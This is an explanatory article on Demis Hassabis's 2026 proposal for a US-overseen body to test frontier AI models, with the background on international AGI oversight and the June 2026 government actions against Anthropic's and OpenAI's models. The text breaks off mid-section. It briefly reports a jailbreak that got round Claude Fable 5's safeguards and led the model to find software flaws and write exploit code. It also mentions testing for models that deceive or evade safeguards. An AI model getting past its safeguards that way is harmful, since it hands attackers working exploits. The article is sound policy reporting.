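# Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for an international AGI watchdog

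## What did Hassabis propose, and why is it compared with the IAEA?

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI company Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In this essay he asked the United States to create a body that would test the most capable AI models before their developers release them. AI companies would pay most of its costs and the federal government would oversee it. Hassabis modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Press reports have since linked the plan to a very different institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments inspect one another's nuclear material.

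### Hassabis, Google DeepMind and AGI

Hassabis is a British AI researcher and Nobel laureate. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Google later bought the company and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other AI research arm. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) lists the laboratory's two best-known results: AlphaGo, which in 2016 became the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 solved a fifty-year-old problem in predicting the structure of proteins. Google DeepMind also builds Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, so Hassabis was running one of the companies his proposed body would regulate.

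The company's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hassabis defines in the essay as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". Others define it less strictly, as any AI that matches human thinking across a range of subjects. In May 2026 Hassabis said that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, as Axios reported in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), and he has given Fast Company Middle East a date of 2030, plus or minus a year. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, thinks it is decades away.

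The plan does not depend on who is right about that, because the body would test models that companies are building now. People in the industry call the most capable models of the day, such as Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, "frontier models". Under Hassabis's more exact definition, a model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. The new body would choose and update the benchmarks. Any organisation with a Frontier-class model would be a "Frontier Lab".

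### The essay of 14 July

Hassabis starts from the worry that companies and countries are racing one another and that, as he writes, frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He thinks researchers can solve the technical problems if they have enough time, but that they don't have enough now.

Hassabis proposes that the United States set up what he calls a Standards Body. Its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", and would be enough to hire leading technical experts and pay for large-scale computing. The body would write the tests, working with federal agencies and the US National Labs, the government's research laboratories, on those related to national security. It would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. At first, AI labs would submit models voluntarily,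 up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", developers could be required to pass it before deploying a frontier model in the US market. The same rules could cover foreign models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

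The voluntary stage was close to existing policy. In June a White House executive order had sought voluntary access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, to test their cyber capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. Hassabis kept the 30 days but proposed testing for a wider range of dangers and giving the work to a new institution. The second stage, in which the tests would become compulsory, would be a larger change. A private body cannot shut a product out of the American market, so the government would have to give its verdicts legal force. Hassabis does not say whether Congress or the president should do this, which agency would supervise the body, or who would decide when the tests were good enough to be compulsory. He also leaves the body's legal form open, suggesting "a federally overseen public-private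 partnership or self-regulatory organisation".

In his essay, Hassabis asks for a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he does not call for an independent majority. He gave more detail about the board in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, published the same day. There he described a board with a majority of independent members, drawn from people such as winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source world.

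It is also unclear to what extent the plan was Google's. Hassabis published the essay on his own Substack, and Axios called it a "personal manifesto", but he signed it with his company titles.

### Two kinds of regulator

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. FINRA, one of the largest in the United States, is a nonprofit funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, as SiliconANGLE explains in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. FINRA writes rules of conduct for brokers, examines their firms, and can fine them or bar them from the industry. Much of its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. The compulsory stage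 of Hassabis's plan would give the Standards Body similar power over AI companies.

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and they are its members and fund its budget. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs "safeguards", the accounting, monitoring and inspections it uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors enter a country under an agreement with that country's government. If the government breaks the agreement, the agency's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency cannot issue fines.

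The body Hassabis proposes is clearly more like FINRA than the other of these two organizations. It would examine companies, get most of its funding from them and answer to one national government. On the international side, he only expresses a hope, near the end of the essay, that an American start would lead other countries to agree on common standards. He proposes no treaty or inspection of states. Foreign developers would be subject to the rules if they wanted to sell in the United States.

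### Where the IAEA comparison comes from

Hassabis names FINRA in the essay but never mentions the IAEA. He uses the word "nuclear" once, in a list of threats that AI may soon pose. He never uses the word "watchdog", which reached the public through headlines, first at Axios and then on an Agence France-Presse report that The Star ran as *After Mythos saga, Google AI boss wants US-led global watchdog* (2026).

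The comparison with the IAEA was reported in August, a few days after Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. The Wall Street Journal reported that in his last weeks in the job he had talked with US officials and the heads of other AI labs about founding an independent safety body for the industry. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) summarised the article on 13 August, Beijing time, in *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026). The Journal's unnamed sources said that Hassabis was devoting more and more of his time to an organisation that would set safety mechanisms and best practices for AGI development, and that he had likened it to the IAEA in conversation with his peers. They also said that early in the summer he had discussed parts of the plan with senior Trump administration officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, one of the president's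 main technology advisers.

The reported comparison is some evidence of Hassabis's ambitions, but it says little about how the Standards Body would work. He made it in private conversation, and the people who relayed it were not named. Hassabis did not respond to the Journal's request for comment. A Google spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the comparison, saying that the safety of advanced models was vital to society and that Hassabis was unusually well placed to advance it. The report is still believable, since Hassabis had invoked the IAEA in public in earlier years. He may have meant that AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology and needs expert inspectors, or that the body should one day be international. In ifeng's account, the sources did not say which feature of the IAEA he had in mind.

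Careless descriptions have added to the confusion. The ifeng summary wrongly calls the IAEA a non-governmental body, and a photo caption in Kahn's (2026) Fortune column calls FINRA, a private regulator, a US agency. In October, The Irish Times ran *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) with a photograph of Hassabis, although the remark attributed to him in the summary and caption is about balancing AI regulation with seizing AI's opportunities.

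### Whom Hassabis had briefed

Before publishing his proposal, Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, the leaders of other AI labs and European officials, Axios reported in July. The Journal reported a month later that Bessent and Kratsios were on the American side of those talks. Some of the lobbying took place in front of the press. At a lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for an international testing forum. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

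"The noises I've been hearing are very positive," Hassabis told Axios about the administration's response. He also said the heads of the other major labs agreed at a high level that "this is where the industry needs to go".

Reactions over the following days supported Hassabis's claim of goodwill among the labs. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both publicly praised the proposal, as Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. The most common description was "thoughtful". This praise did not commit anyone to a budget or a binding test.

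His claim about the administration is harder to check. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026), published two days after the essay, reported that the administration publicly favoured deregulation and resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" (the FDA approves new medicines in the United States), while officials privately admitted that they could not leave the industry entirely alone. That account is consistent with officials being encouraging in private meetings but reluctant to act.

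Hassabis told Axios that the work should take "months" and that ideally the body would be running "before year-end". That left five and a half months to settle its legal form, secure funding, appoint a board and write the first tests. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

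### Main events, June to December 2026

- **June:** The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company takes both offline for more than two weeks, The Star reports.
- **June:** A White House executive order seeks voluntary access to frontier models before release.
- **June:** Hassabis and Amodei call for a US-led AI coalition at the G7 summit in Évian.
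- **14 July:** Hassabis publishes his essay proposing the Standards Body.
- **5 August:** Google announces that Hassabis will give up the chief executive's post, as Axios reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026); he becomes chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.
- **By 12 August:** The Wall Street Journal reports that Hassabis has likened the planned body to the IAEA.
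- **September:** Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight, under the reported working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).
- **14 October:** Hassabis, now chair, calls for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, The Irish Times reports.
- **31 December:** The year-end target that Hassabis gave for having the body in operation.

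## What kinds of oversight had Hassabis called for before?

Before July 2026, Hassabis usually argued that oversight of AGI had to be international. He pointed to three organisations as models: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses evidence; CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where countries pool their research; and the IAEA, which monitors and inspects. Earlier, he and DeepMind's other founders had tried to limit what Google could do with their laboratory.

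### Oversight inside Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology. Hassabis also insisted that the contract rule out military uses, as Perrigo reports in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame* (2025), a profile for TIME. The founders then spent years asking for a separate legal structure to make the laboratory more independent of Google. Google ended those talks in 2021 without agreeing.

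The military clause also disappeared over several corporate restructurings, and by 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. In an interview published that April, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to get the computing power he needed for AGI. Hassabis said he had not. He said the world had become "a much more dangerous place" and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win. He added that open-weight models had already made similar technology available to everyone, and that DeepMind had something like a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity.

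The arrangements all depended on Google's continued consent, and no regulator or other outside body could hold the company to them.

### The models he named in 2023

In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis mainly asked other researchers to be careful. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told TIME, comparing some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". In interviews the following year, he talked about institutions, citing the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA.

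*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) examined what international bodies could do about advanced AI and which existing bodies they might copy. Three of its eleven authors, including Lewis Ho, worked at Google DeepMind, and others came from OpenAI and universities. Hassabis was not an author, but the paper carefully examines the institutional models he was talking about.

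The IPCC does no research of its own, but its experts review published work and write assessments for governments, whose representatives go through the key documents line by line. An AI version would give governments a shared account of what the technology can do and how dangerous it is. This would help with a problem Hassabis has often raised, that Turing Award winners disagree about whether advanced AI will be hard to control. But the body would have no power over laboratories, so it could warn that a model was dangerous but could not stop its release. It would also have much less research to draw on than the climate panel. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023.

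CERN dates from 1954. Niels Bohr and other leading scientists had lobbied European governments for a joint physics laboratory to help rebuild the continent's science after the war, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. CERN's member states share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. An AI version would bring researchers from many countries and companies into one project. If the leading developers all joined, they would have less reason to race one another and more time to work on safety. But the project would do little about people who misuse models that are already public, or about a government or company that carried on alone. Its members would also have to agree on who controlled what they built.

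A body like the IAEA would monitor the outsiders, looking for dangerous projects and checking whether developers were keeping to agreed rules. The usual suggestion is that it inspect large data centres, because training the most advanced models takes so much computing power. But somebody else would have to work out what a safe project looks like before inspectors could check for one, and they couldn't inspect a country that refused to let them in.

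### Four institutions and their obstacles

Ho and colleagues list eight jobs an international body might do, from supporting safety research to controlling the supply of AI chips, and group most of them into four possible institutions. They leave open whether governments should create new organisations or adapt existing ones.

| Proposed institution | Existing models | What it would do | Main obstacles |
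|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Build expert agreement on the opportunities and risks | Too little research to assess; political pressure on the experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), Financial Action Task Force, IAEA | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | Slow standard-setting; states that won't join; deciding which systems to cover |
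| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it | Spreading dangerous technology; poor countries may lack the means to use it |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the ITER fusion project | Give leading researchers computing power and models for safety research | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from the labs |

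The governance organisation comes closest to what Hassabis later proposed, and the paper describes several levels of monitoring it might use. At the weakest level, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger approach would resemble that of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and examines whether each government has adopted good regulations. Inspecting data centres would be the most intrusive option. The paper predicts that agreement will become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, because states fear both that rivals will cheat and that inspectors will steal their secrets.

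They also suggest market access as one incentive for states to join. Countries could refuse to import AI from places that the organisation had not certified, just as they close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification. Hassabis's July plan uses the same incentive, except that an American body would set the standard.

Several of these schemes would become harder to maintain over time. The paper cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, many smaller data centres will be able to train a model within a few years that only a giant one can train today, and inspectors will have far more places to watch. The same trend makes it hard to say which models the rules should cover, because last year's frontier model soon becomes easy to train and common.

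The CERN-like institution in the paper would do safety research, while Hassabis wanted a "CERN for AGI" that would take part in building AGI itself. The paper raises the concern that companies might not let even a safety institution study their models. Hassabis's version would ask much more of them, because they would have to share their most valuable work.

### A "CERN for AGI" and a "technical UN", 2025

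In February 2025 Hassabis appeared with Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Paris, around the time of the AI Action Summit there (transcript in Gee, 2026, *Letters #314/315*, a newsletter). Asked whether countries would eventually accept global norms, Hassabis said he hoped for "an international research collaboration on the last few steps" towards the first AGIs. Asked later whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, he said he worried about such things all the time and that the people leading the technology probably carried too much responsibility. He said this was why he and others wanted new institutions, including an equivalent of the IAEA to monitor both sensible and riskier projects. Ideally something like the United Nations would govern AI, he said, but given the state of geopolitics that "doesn't seem very possible".

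He set out the same scheme more fully in other remarks that month, which the Indian outlets NewsX and NDTV later quoted. A CERN for AGI would do the research and try to make it as safe as possible. An institute like the IAEA would "monitor unsafe projects and sort of deal with those". A body above them, which he called a "technical UN", would give many countries a say in how to use and deploy the systems.

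The parts fit together fairly well. The research project would slow the race among those who joined, the monitor would watch everyone else, and the larger forum would decide what AGI was for, which neither scientists nor inspectors have the authority to settle. The phrase "sort of deal with" is the weak point, because a monitor that finds an unsafe project may not be able to stop it, especially if a powerful government is running it. Hassabis did not explain whether his monitor would have more enforcement power than the IAEA has.

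"But it has to be international," Hassabis said of AI rules in an interview at the Paris summit for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), because otherwise nations would compete. Axios noted that he had no specific plan for getting countries to cooperate, beyond saying that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part. Cooperation was limited at the summit itself, where the United States and Britain refused to sign a closing statement that critics had already faulted for containing no enforceable commitments. Hassabis compared the problem with climate change, where he thought countries were cooperating less than before.

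Through the spring and summer he kept asking for international rules while sounding less hopeful about getting them. In the April interview with Perrigo he wanted international standards for how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them, and how people deploy and use them. He named the same subject when Perrigo asked what kept him up at night. On 2 June he called for "smart, adaptable regulation" at the South by Southwest festival in London, according to AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). He meant rules that could change with the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind chief urges smarter AI regulation*. He also said that no regulation would be meaningful without some international cooperation, which was "looking quite difficult", AFP reported.

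### Davos, January 2026

Hassabis made two relevant appearances at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. In the first, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support pausing work on larger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if every other big AI company in the world was willing to do the same. "I think so," he said, in a passage that the writer Robert Wright quoted in a newsletter and that *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces. He said it had always been his dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. He was agreeing to pause if every other big company did, which no company was in a position to arrange.

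He also shared a stage with Amodei again, in a session chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said international cooperation was "vitally needed" and gave "minimum safety standards for deployment" as an example of what countries might agree on. He thought it might also be good to move slightly slower than even he was predicting, so that society could get things right, but said this would take coordination.

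Minimum standards for releasing a model were a more modest request than the one he had made in Paris, because countries could agree on them without building AGI together or letting inspectors into one another's data centres. They were also closer to the work he later proposed for the Standards Body.

Minton Beddoes told Amodei that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are". Amodei answered that he too would like a slower pace, but that rival countries were building the same technology and he saw little chance of an enforceable agreement to slow down. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China so that the race would be between companies like his and Hassabis's, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out. Hassabis also wanted more time, but he still hoped for an understanding that included China. When Minton Beddoes remarked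 at the end that perhaps everyone should hope AGI took longer, Hassabis said he would prefer that. She replied that he and Amodei could do something about it.

In April he was still stressing that many countries needed to be involved. At a London event for *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, he said that the people making AI "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." (Ahmed, *Forget the chatbot wars*, 2026). He said that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered more to him than the commercial race, but that it would be very hard in the current geopolitical climate.

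### What had changed by July

Three months later he proposed a body that one country would start and oversee. The proposal also differed from his earlier plans in funding, timing and how companies would build AGI. Governments pay for the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA, whereas AI companies would pay for most of the Standards Body. The monitor he described in 2025 would have watched projects during development, but the new body would test models shortly before release. Companies would keep competing to build AGI separately, without the joint project he had once wanted for the last steps.

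His aims had changed much less. He still thought racing made AI more dangerous, wanted a way to slow down, and hoped for rules that many countries would share.

Hassabis has explained parts of the change. He wanted the United States to lead because of its technical and economic standing, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. He told Axios that the government's sudden action against Anthropic's models in June had been "a bit of a wake-up call", which Axios took to mean that Washington needed a more durable system than improvised orders. Neither remark explains why the American body should come before an international one.

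The most likely reason Hassabis turned to a national body, though this is an inference, is that he thought time was running out for an international agreement. In January he still put AGI five to ten years away, but in May he told Axios it might take four years or less. He had also been saying since early 2025 that international agreement looked unlikely, and a national body needs only one government's consent.

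Ho and colleagues had considered this kind of shortcut in 2023. They thought a small group of leading countries might have to deal with urgent risks first because it can decide faster, but warned that countries left out at the start might be harder to bring in later. China is the obvious example, and ITPro found it unclear why China would heed an American standards body.

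## Why did he make the proposal in July 2026?

Hassabis published his essay six weeks after President Trump signed an executive order on AI and five days after OpenAI released a model that officials had asked it to hold back. In between, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Officials had no settled procedure for either intervention. These events explain much of the timing, though Hassabis had already been promoting his plan in private for months.

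### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. According to PBS, he cancelled because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. The version he signed allowed 30 days, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

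The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary scheme for early access. The NSA's director would use the measurements to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the scheme, developers would let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with officials. The same part of the order rules out using it to justify compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

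The agencies had until 1 August, according to a summary of the order by Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Latham & Watkins. So when the first disputes arose in June, the government had not yet written the procedure it had promised.

### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A source told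 Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

The department's letter did not specify the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got round its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

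Anthropic considered this routine defensive work. In its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable did little to stop them from finding such flaws with AI. Anthropic was defending its own product, and most of the public technical detail comes from the company. However, it reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre later examined both Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

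The department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but had never issued one this broad.

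Officials improvised the rest, because no rule specified how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing a model, or what fix the government would accept. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Just Security noted that, because the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, some people speculated that the government was singling the company out. The secrecy fed this suspicion, since outsiders had no published criteria to check it against.

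Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Both models returned the next day.

### The lunch at Évian

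The G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of the AI companies on 17 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline. Manthorpe (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* that, according to people familiar with the talks, nobody mentioned the incident directly. Hassabis described his plan there, a month before he published it, and said he had been working on it. He suggested an international, US-led "technical standards body that is supported by leading labs", which could change its standards every quarter as new risks appeared.

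Other governments had a more immediate worry, which was losing access to American AI models. President Macron of France said the action against Anthropic had shown that one government could "turn off the switch" (Nusca, 2026, *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*). The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could keep using advanced American models (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

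The G7 had no procedure for any of this. Its leaders agreed in writing to share data, impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing AI models, according to Bitter (2026), *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. But they issued no joint declaration on access to the models, and Macron said only that several democracies would start building a platform for common standards in the coming months, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*.

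### GPT-5.6 and the talks on standards

A week later two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

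OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the restriction as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. No order compelled OpenAI to limit the release, but Anthropic's general-use model was still offline, and Axios later wrote that OpenAI hoped to avoid the same outcome. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

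The arrangement resembled the scheme in the executive order, with early access first for the government and then for a selected group of partners. Officials were in effect using a framework they had not finished. They also sought approval from several agencies, although the order had ruled out compulsory clearance. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the White House cleared a public release for 9 July after tests and discussions with OpenAI executives.

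By then the government was seeking a more regular arrangement, and the Financial Times reported that it was negotiating voluntary standards with the companies on benchmarks, release timetables, and who could use new models in the United States and abroad. Stan (2026) wrote in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that an announcement could come within a week. Anthropic was also working with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. Their draft would consider how much an attacker gained from a jailbreak, how many kinds of attack it allowed, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

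Hassabis published his proposal 18 days before the agencies' deadline, while companies and officials were still deciding the rules. Axios reported that Amodei and Altman also published regulatory plans within about five weeks of his. It was a good time to influence the rules, whether or not he chose it for that reason.

### Hassabis's argument

Hassabis doesn't lay out his case as a formal argument, but it is possible to reconstruct one from the essay and his interview with Axios:

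1. AGI is probably only a few years away.
2. Researchers can solve the technical safety problems if they have enough time, but commercial and national rivalry is denying them that time.
3. AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them, and even the experts disagree about what will happen.
4. Improvised government orders are a poor way to deal with dangerous models.
5. The United States should therefore set up the Standards Body soon.

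The point about improvised orders comes from the interview. The essay never mentions Anthropic's models or the government's action against them.

The events of May and June support his claim about rivalry. Trump delayed even a voluntary review because he worried about losing ground to China, and the review period fell by two thirds. Hassabis had already told Axios (2025) that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more its development turns into a race. But competition had not stopped safety work altogether. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. It is also unclear how much time researchers would need. In the essay, Hassabis's confidence that they can solve the problems rests on a general faith in human ingenuity.

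The Fable dispute illustrates how far understanding lags behind. Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, but Amazon's researchers still found a way round them within days. Experts then disagreed about whether the weakness mattered, and settling how dangerous it was took longer than finding it because the industry had no common measure of severity.

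Hassabis is clearly right that the June orders were a poor substitute for a system, but it is less clear that his Standards Body would have prevented them. The government had already tested Fable before its release, and the jailbreak became known afterwards, so another review of up to 30 days might have missed it too. Hassabis gives this problem one sentence in his essay, proposing that labs work with the body on "any critical post-release vulnerabilities". He doesn't explain who would decide that a vulnerability was critical. The Commerce Department would also keep its export powers unless Congress changed the law, so it could still withdraw a model that had passed every test. A respected technical body would probably have shortened the argument over the Amazon report, which would have helped Anthropic's customers a good deal, but it could not have stopped officials from acting first.

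### How close is AGI?

At Évian, Hassabis gave a timeline of three to five years, or 2029 to 2031. He was the most cautious of the three lab chiefs there. Amodei expected AI to be better than humans at everything within one to two years, and Altman expected systems of "astonishing power" in another year or two, according to Manthorpe.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, considers a "minimal AGI" possible as early as 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*. All four men helped found companies that build AI, so their broad agreement is weak evidence that AGI is close.

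Their dates are not strictly comparable either, because they were not all describing the same thing. An AI could outperform experts at most kinds of work and fall short of AGI as Hassabis defines it. But a system that beat experts at almost everything would still pose most of the dangers he wants to test for.

Some researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has called the idea of general intelligence based on language models "complete BS", according to The Decoder. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, have less sweeping doubts. In July The Decoder described both as thinking that AI still could not truly innovate. Hassabis accepts that making models larger brings smaller gains than it once did, but he told the interviewer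 Harry Stebbings that the returns were "still very substantial", according to a transcript on Versolexis.

The disagreement is too wide to treat the estimate of three to five years as established, so it matters how much his argument depends on it.

### If AGI takes much longer

Most of the case for testing would hold even if AGI took much longer to arrive. The models that alarmed officials in June fell well short of AGI by Hassabis's definition, but the government still had to decide what to do about them. In his interview with Axios, he called today's cyber risks "warning shots" and said that within 18 months the same capabilities, along with much more dangerous biological and nuclear ones, could be in open-source models that no government can control. That would be around January 2028, before even he expects AGI.

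Axios gives no evidence for the 18-month figure. If it is roughly right, that is a reason to begin testing quickly, but the plan is limited because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it. Hassabis added that the major labs' future proprietary models would be dangerous too, so the body would have plenty to test even if the figure is wrong.

A longer timeline would do more to weaken his case for haste. If AGI were 20 years away, Congress would have time to design a public regulator, and the United States could negotiate with other countries before setting its own standards. A voluntary, company-funded scheme is easier to defend as an emergency measure than as a permanent institution. There would also be less reason for a coordinated slowdown, since researchers would already have more of the time he says they need.

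If the earlier end of Amodei's estimate is right, AI could be better than humans at everything by mid-2027, about six months after Hassabis's target date for having the body running. The tests might still be voluntary then, because he set no date for making them compulsory.

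## How would the body test and clear a model?

Hassabis describes the procedure in a few paragraphs. He goes into a fair amount of detail about what the tests should cover but says very little about what would happen if a model did badly.

### Which models count

Hassabis would let the Standards Body choose the benchmarks that determine whether a model is Frontier-class. He doesn't say whether they should measure general ability, such as reasoning and coding, or dangerous abilities in particular. A small model built for biology research might score poorly on general benchmarks and still help someone design a pathogen. If the body used only general benchmarks, that model would be exempt.

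The exemption covers "any non-frontier models, say from startups or academia". Start-ups and universities are only examples, so the exemption depends on a model's scores, not the size of its maker. A start-up with a high-scoring model would become a Frontier Lab, while Google could presumably release a small version of Gemini without review.

Hassabis wants the body to update the thresholds regularly "to keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", which suggests that the required scores would rise as models improve. That would keep the number of models to test manageable, but a model that could hack as well as Claude Mythos 5 would eventually become exempt while being no less dangerous. Hassabis himself warned Axios that open-source models could have today's cyber capabilities within 18 months, and by then those models may be far enough behind the frontier to be exempt. If the body kept the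 scores fixed instead, it would have more models to test every year, many of them from the small developers he wants to spare. It could avoid this problem by setting a separate, fixed threshold for each dangerous ability, but he doesn't discuss that option.

Another practical difficulty is that somebody has to run the benchmarks on an unreleased model before anyone knows whether it is Frontier-class. The lab would probably do this itself. Under President Trump's June order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026), a developer can ask the government to determine whether a model still in development is covered, but Hassabis describes no equivalent.

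### Capability and compute thresholds

Hassabis would identify powerful models by what they can do, whereas several existing rules identify them by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

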